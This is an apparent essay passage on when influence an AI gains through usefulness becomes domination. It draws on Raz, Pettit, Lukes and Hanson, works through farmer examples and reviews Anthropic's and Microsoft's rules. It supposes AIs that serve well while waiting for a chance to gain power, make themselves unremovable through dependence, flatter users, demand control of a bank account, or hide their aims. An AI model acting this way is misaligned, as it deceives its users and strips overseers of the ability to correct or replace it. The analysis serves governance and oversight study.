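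Good service is little evidence that an AI has such a constraint, since an AI waiting for a better chance serves just as well. Developers who select for good service therefore won't favour the AI that has the constraint.

An AI constrained from using coercion could still use persuasion, which may be enough once people depend on the AI too much to remove it. An AI whose goals include leaving people able to refuse would have a reason not to let its influence grow that far.

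## Whether influence earned by usefulness is benign

The strongest argument that influence earned by usefulness is benign is that people who follow useful advice usually choose to, benefit from it and can stop. If the boiler repairer's work got worse, her neighbours would ring a plumber instead. She knows this, so she has a reason to do good work even if all she wants is someone to mind her children.

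Some of the evidence about AI fits this picture. Most of the daily users Beacock and colleagues studied felt they gained from AI, and players in Brinkmann's experiment kept what they had learned from machines. Sharma and colleagues also pointed out that deference isn't the same as disempowerment.

### When obeying makes sense

In *The Problem of Authority*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz asks what could justify "subjecting one's will to that of another". He answers that an authority must serve the people who obey it, a view he calls the service conception. The authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to those people. Under what Raz calls the normal justification thesis, they should also be likely to follow those reasons better by obeying the directives than by relying on their own judgement.

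Suppose a man is allergic to penicillin, and so has a reason to avoid it whether or not he knows which tablets contain it. A pharmacist would pick a safe tablet 95 times in 100, and the man would pick one 60 times. If he overrules the pharmacist whenever they disagree, he always ends up with his own choice and is still right only 60 times. To benefit from the pharmacist's knowledge, he has to follow the advice even when he would have chosen differently. This is why Raz thought a legitimate directive should replace a person's own weighing of the reasons instead of being one more thing to weigh.

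He did not mean that people should ignore obvious mistakes. If only one of thirty numbers has a decimal part, a person can see that a whole-number total is wrong without redoing the sum. People can spot a clear error like this, however small, without being as good at the task as the adviser.

In Raz's account, people can have reasons to do things they don't want to do. A woman who has wronged her sister, for example, has a reason to apologise even if she doesn't feel like it. A chatbot that takes her side may please her, but it fails the test because it makes her less likely to apologise.

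Raz added two limits that matter for AI. First, in some matters deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, so a chatbot that could predict happy marriages would still have no authority to choose someone's husband. Second, people must be able to know that an authority meets the test. Placani uses this second limit to criticise Raz's account in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The difficulty is that people most need an expert when they know little about a subject, which is also when they are worst at recognising one.

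### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the best-known argument that good treatment is not enough to make someone free. In *Republicanism* (1997), he imagines a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. In Pettit's view, the slave still isn't free, because he can do as he likes only as long as the master allows it. Oberman's measure of a person's power draws on this idea of freedom, which Pettit calls non-domination.

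Unused power can also change how people behave. The slave watches the master's moods and keeps his complaints to himself. A hospital that can't run without its scheduling system might likewise stop reporting the supplier's faults, even though nobody has threatened it, and would then look satisfied to outsiders.

Pettit's standard of non-domination is less demanding than it may seem, because it rules out only those skilled advisers whom nobody can restrain or replace. A surgical patient is at the surgeon's mercy for an hour or two, but a surgeon who abuses that position can lose her licence or go to prison, and the patient chose her and can choose someone else next time.

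It is less clear that software can be a master. Domination in Pettit's sense requires an agent that could decide to interfere. A program that sorts appointments doesn't decide anything in that sense, but the company that owns it does, so the company could dominate the hospital. An AI that chose its actions to keep its influence might also count as such an agent. Lazar's *Automatic Authorities* (2024) opens with the philosopher John Dewey's remark that a tool could become a master "not because it has a will but because man has not". Even if this isn't domination, because the tool has no will, the people subject to it have lost the ability to choose otherwise.

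### Influence over what people want

Raz and Pettit both allow for a person who knows what she wants and resents being steered away from it. The sociologist Steven Lukes was interested in people who don't resent it. In *Power: A Radical View* (1974), he described three dimensions of power: winning an open disagreement, keeping a subject off the agenda so that no open disagreement takes place, and shaping what people want so that they see nothing to disagree about.

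Lukes illustrated the argument with Matthew Crenson's research on air pollution in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed controls in 1949, but Gary waited until 1962. U.S. Steel had built Gary and was responsible for much of its prosperity. The company hardly had to lobby against controls, because its reputation kept the subject from coming up.

Gary is relevant because the company's influence came partly from being useful, but the case is ambiguous. The people of Gary may have wanted clean air and thought it pointless to ask, or they may have really preferred secure jobs. Lukes reasonably assumed that people would rather not breathe poison if it made no difference to their jobs, but that doesn't show how they would have weighed clean air against their jobs.

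The same difficulty arises with the AI summaries that shifted readers' opinions in the Yale experiment, and with the assistants in the trust trap. But parents, teachers and newspapers also shape what people want, and no one can avoid such influence. A fair test is whether someone would keep a desire or opinion after learning where it came from and hearing the case against it. A person who came to enjoy opera because a chatbot kept recommending it would probably still enjoy it. Someone who came to think her sister is a terrible person, after months of hearing only her own side repeated back to her, might change her mind.

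### Does a crowd enforce prestige?

The economist Robin Hanson disputes that people grant prestige freely. In *Prestige As Mob-Enforced Dominance*, he points out that academics who review papers according to their private opinions may not be asked again, and that conference organisers who leave out the expected speakers are punished for it. Elite firms hire people with prestigious records partly because the firms' customers would face criticism for buying less prestigious advice. Hanson concludes that dominance and prestige both rest on power, because a crowd enforces prestige by punishing people, as a dominant person does directly.

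People still defer when there is no crowd to punish them, so a crowd can't be the whole explanation. Players in Brand's online quiz followed popularity when they had no better information, though nobody would have punished them for ignoring it. The neighbour alone in her cellar still follows the boiler repairer's advice. Hanson's examples are mostly about whom people honour in public, not whose judgement they use in private. A commenter on the essay thought Hanson had understated the other functions of prestige, and he replied that he had never said there was only one.

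Hanson was partly replying to Kevin Simler's *Social Status* (2015), which argues that people defer out of self-interest to those who would make useful allies. Simler doubts that people defer mainly to learn, since he admires Meryl Streep without wanting to act, and the world's best chess player respects grandmasters who have little to teach him. Simler's theory fits chatbots better than the information-goods theory does, because a user can value a chatbot highly without hoping to learn how it works.

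Simler's main example is the Arabian babbler, a small desert bird. Babblers compete to feed one another and to stand guard, and the others defer to the most helpful birds because they want to keep them in the group. A babbler without a group, he notes, often falls prey to hawks. So a low-ranking bird's deference is voluntary in that no other bird forces it, but the bird couldn't easily leave. People who depend on an AI could be in the same position, even with no crowd involved.

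Hanson's crowd may matter more in institutions than in private life. Suppose following an AI's recommendation costs a doctor 3 in time and trouble and brings a benefit of b. A doctor who goes against it suffers a penalty of 4x, where x is the share of colleagues who follow it. The doctor follows the AI when

b + 4x > 3.

If b is 5, every doctor follows the AI whatever their colleagues do. Suppose the AI gets worse and b falls to 1. Each doctor loses 2 by following it but would lose 4 by being the only one to stop, so they all carry on, even though they could stop together without loss. The penalty for stopping alone might be facing awkward questions in court without being able to say that everybody does the same. In such a profession, widespread deference would be poor evidence that the AI is still any good, and doctors would be freer to withdraw as a group than individually.

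### Three advisers

Imagine three farmers who each make 100 decisions a year about planting, watering and spraying. A right decision is worth £1,000 more than a wrong one. Before they had AI advisers, each farmer got 70 decisions right a year. Now all three follow their advisers every time.

The first farmer has a competent adviser and could switch to an equally good rival for £1,000. The second farmer's adviser is just as competent but has no rival, and the farmer is so out of practice that she would get only 50 decisions right by herself. The third farmer's adviser works out what she already wants to do and warmly recommends it. This farmer could also switch to a competent rival for £1,000.

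| Adviser | Right decisions now | Right decisions after leaving | Effect of leaving in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and replaceable | 90 | 90 | Loses £1,000 |
| Competent and irreplaceable | 90 | 50 | Loses £40,000 |
| Flattering | 70 | 90 | Gains £19,000 |

A record of how often the three farmers obey would show no difference between them. If asked, all three would probably say they were happy.

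The second adviser could charge £39,000 a year and the farmer would still be better off staying with it. That would leave her with £51,000 from her right decisions, compared with £70,000 if she had never used an adviser. So an adviser that has only given good advice can become able to take more than it gave. An AI that wanted power as a means might ask for control of the farm's bank account instead of a fee. As long as it asks for nothing, it passes Raz's main test, since she acts better with it than without it, but on Pettit's account she already has a master.

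The flatterer fails Raz's test because its farmer would be better off without it. It has no hold over her of the kind Pettit describes, because she could leave tomorrow but doesn't want to. It is odd to say that it influences her when she would have done the same things anyway, but agreement can harden people's views, as it did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments on quarrels. The flatterer can also later use her goodwill to recommend something she would once have refused. Integrity Institute's *Claude's AI Constitution Series* describes feedback loops in which a chatbot keeps validating a user's views without the friction another person would supply, and lists lonely and grieving people among those at risk.

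*Beyond Interaction*, a paper on which relationships between people and AI assistants are appropriate, lists exploiting emotional dependence and creating material dependence as separate risks. The farmers' cases show why these risks need separate remedies. The second farmer would be free to leave her adviser if she had a rival one, but even a perfect audit of her current adviser would not make her more able to leave. The third farmer already has a rival adviser available, so providing one would not help, but honest feedback might.

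### What separates a benign adviser from the others

The first adviser seems benign, and comparing the farmers suggests three of the reasons. The adviser is competent, unlike the flatterer. Its farmer has an alternative she can use, unlike the farmer whose adviser is irreplaceable. She must also be able to check the adviser's competence, or she wouldn't know when to use the alternative.

It is hard to check an adviser's reliability without seeing how many of its recommendations turn out. Suppose a farmer sees the results of 30 decisions and keeps her adviser if at least 25 were right. She would have about a 7% chance of wrongly dismissing an adviser that is right 90% of the time, and about an 8% chance of wrongly keeping one that is right 70% of the time. Those error rates are tolerable, and a farmer can collect 30 results in a few months. But people choose a career or a spouse only a few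 times, and they rarely find out how the other choice would have gone. For advice on such matters, the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as independent tests or long studies of many users. This evidence partly meets the requirement that people can know an authority is legitimate, provided they have good reason to trust the testers.

Suppose two kinds of seed grow equally well, and the first adviser always recommends the one sold by a company that pays it a commission. The farmer loses nothing and still makes 90 right decisions. But if every farmer's adviser does the same, the company ends up controlling the region's seed supply without any farmer knowing she helped. An adviser should therefore also disclose its aims and those of whoever pays for it.

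Disclosure would not be enough if the adviser began to use its standing outside the area where that standing was earned. A farmer who has had ten good harvests on its advice might ask it how to vote in the council election. Its record with crops is no evidence that it can judge councillors, just as the hunter's aim was no evidence about carrots. Raz thought authority was piecemeal in this way, so someone could have it over one person in one area but not over other people or in other areas. There should be limits on what an adviser's influence is used for, and they should be firmest where the adviser or its owner could gain.

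These conditions mostly concern the relationship between the AI and its users, so they can be effective whatever the AI wants. If a farmer can tell when her AI adviser gets worse and can switch to another, an AI that wants influence purely as a means must stay useful to keep it. Disclosure is the least reliable condition, because an AI with hidden aims has a strong reason to keep them hidden, and good service reveals little about them. People should therefore want the other conditions to hold even if they believe what an AI tells them about itself.

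The conditions can also be partly met. Most people can't check their accountant's work very well, and changing accountants is a nuisance, but few would call the relationship sinister. The risk is greater when an adviser is both hard to check and hard to replace, because then neither the user's judgement nor her freedom to leave can correct it.

### When a whole society depends on the same systems

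Suppose 10,000 farmers in a region each choose to rely on an AI, and the region's human agronomists could take on only 200 more clients between them. Any one farmer could leave tomorrow, but if they all tried to leave at once, 9,800 of them would find no one to help. When each farmer signed up, she was right that she could leave later, but only if the others stayed.

The farmers would also share their adviser's mistakes. If 10,000 farmers each got 90% of their decisions right independently, about 1,000 of them would be wrong on any given decision, and the rest could make up the shortfall. If they all follow one AI that is also right 90% of the time, they are all wrong together one time in ten. The average farmer does equally well either way, so she has no private reason to worry, even though a shared mistake might leave the region short of food.

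An AI's influence can also affect people who never agreed to it. Cyr (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, applies Raz's account to government and separates theoretical authority, which gives people reasons to believe something, from practical authority, which gives them reasons to act. An AI that forecasts floods has at most theoretical authority, but one that orders a village to leave has been given practical authority, and the villagers can't opt out as a customer could. Even an office that treats AI output only as advice might come to act on it every time.

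Raz's test is applied to one person at a time, and an authority passes if that person would do better by obeying it. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the test fails to capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. One reason to agree is that citizens usually want a say as well as good results. If an AI wrote better tax laws than a parliament could, every taxpayer might be better off, but they would still lose something if they could no longer change the laws.

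On the other hand, societies already depend on the electricity grid, which hardly anyone could give up, and most people don't feel oppressed by it. Governments regulate the price, hospitals keep generators, and engineers know how to restart the system after a failure. This suggests that collective dependence can be acceptable if public institutions keep the power to set terms. But AI, unlike the grid, could also advise its regulators. A government that relied on AI to assess the risks of relying on AI would find it harder to keep its judgement independent, even if every report it received was honest.

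Individual consent is therefore not enough, and it may not always be necessary. A parliament can approve taxes on behalf of people who voted against them, and it might approve a national system of AI advice in the same way. But it can't consent on behalf of later parliaments that will have no practical way to reverse the decision. To keep the decision reversible, it would have to pay for things that look wasteful while the AI works well, such as staff who can still do the job and regular days on which they do it without the AI.

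### What developers' rules cover

AI companies have begun to write rules for their models that touch on both reliance and power. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it uses in training. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company was moving away from training the model to follow a simple list of principles. Anthropic now also explains its reasons, though it keeps a few firm rules.

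Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone can reasonably ask for a piece of code without wanting a programming lesson. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic also wants people's trust in AI to depend on whether the AI deserves it, which is close to the requirement that users can check competence.

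Reflection works better as a standard for the programmer than for the flattered farmer. The farmer would endorse her adviser if asked, because it has spent a year agreeing with her. The standard therefore has to be what she would think with better information, and someone must judge what that would be. Often Claude will have to make that judgment in the middle of a conversation, knowing only what she has told it.

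A blunter rule has problems too. *AI Craziness Mitigation Efforts* quotes an instruction that Claude be "especially careful" not to let users become emotionally attached to it or dependent on it. One reader objected that this could be bad for users who have no other relationships. Dependence is most dangerous for people with the worst alternatives, but a sudden refusal would also hurt them most.

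Anthropic asks Claude not to gain or keep power in unauthorised ways, and forbids it to help any group seize illegitimate, near-total control over society. Claude is supposed to judge legitimacy by factors such as whether the process was fair and whether the power remains accountable and is used openly. These rules fit blackmail and stolen computing power well, but fit earned influence less well, because people who find an AI useful give it permission at every step. Anthropic also urges extreme caution about giving AI high-stakes power that no one can take back, but the hospital with the scheduling system never made a decision to do that. It renewed a contract ten times, and by the tenth renewal the arrangement was very hard to reverse.

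Anthropic also earns money when people rely on Claude. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* lists among its unresolved questions how Claude should take Anthropic's interests into account, and how and when the company will amend the constitution.

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models on 14 September 2026. Its overriding aim is that "humans must retain meaningful control over AI" (quoted in Tilo, 2026, *Microsoft underscores human oversight in draft code of conduct on AI*). *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code* (Gibson, 2026) lists red lines that neither customers nor users can override. Models may not use deceptive or self-reinforcing mechanisms to evade oversight. They also may not resist correction or shutdown by authorised people, or expand their goals beyond those they are given.

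*Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) reports that the code requires autonomous work to have an agreed stopping point, after which a model needs new authorisation to continue. Models may not hide information from human auditors, and they must fail at a task if succeeding would meaningfully violate the code. The code ranks first, the policies of the business deploying the model second, and the preferences of its users third. This ordering makes it important to disclose aims, since a user may want to know whose policies are shaping the advice.

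Hennis notes that the draft covers only Microsoft's own models, not the others Microsoft hosts, and that the company was not yet using the draft in training. Microsoft planned to publish a revised version towards the end of the year and start using it in 2027.

A model could obey the shutdown rule and still be impossible to remove in practice. The authorised person at the hospital can shut the system down, but the operations will stop too. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) has a similar limit. It defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control until people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut it down. That definition covers what a model does to its overseers, but a hospital can lose its alternatives just because the model does good work. The framework also tracks a model's ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale".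 A chatbot that had learned to flatter because users liked it might distort many beliefs without any strategy, and it isn't clear whether that would count.

Tilo also quotes Microsoft's rejection of legal personhood and rights for AI, which conflicts with Salib and Goldstein's proposal to give AIs property and contract rights. Refusing those rights would keep an AI poorer but also give it less reason to cooperate. Anthropic and Microsoft can train models to be honest about their aims and to stop when told, but that training won't keep the hospital's former schedulers' skills current or make a rival's system accept the hospital's records. The hospital would have to arrange those things itself, or a regulator would have to require them.
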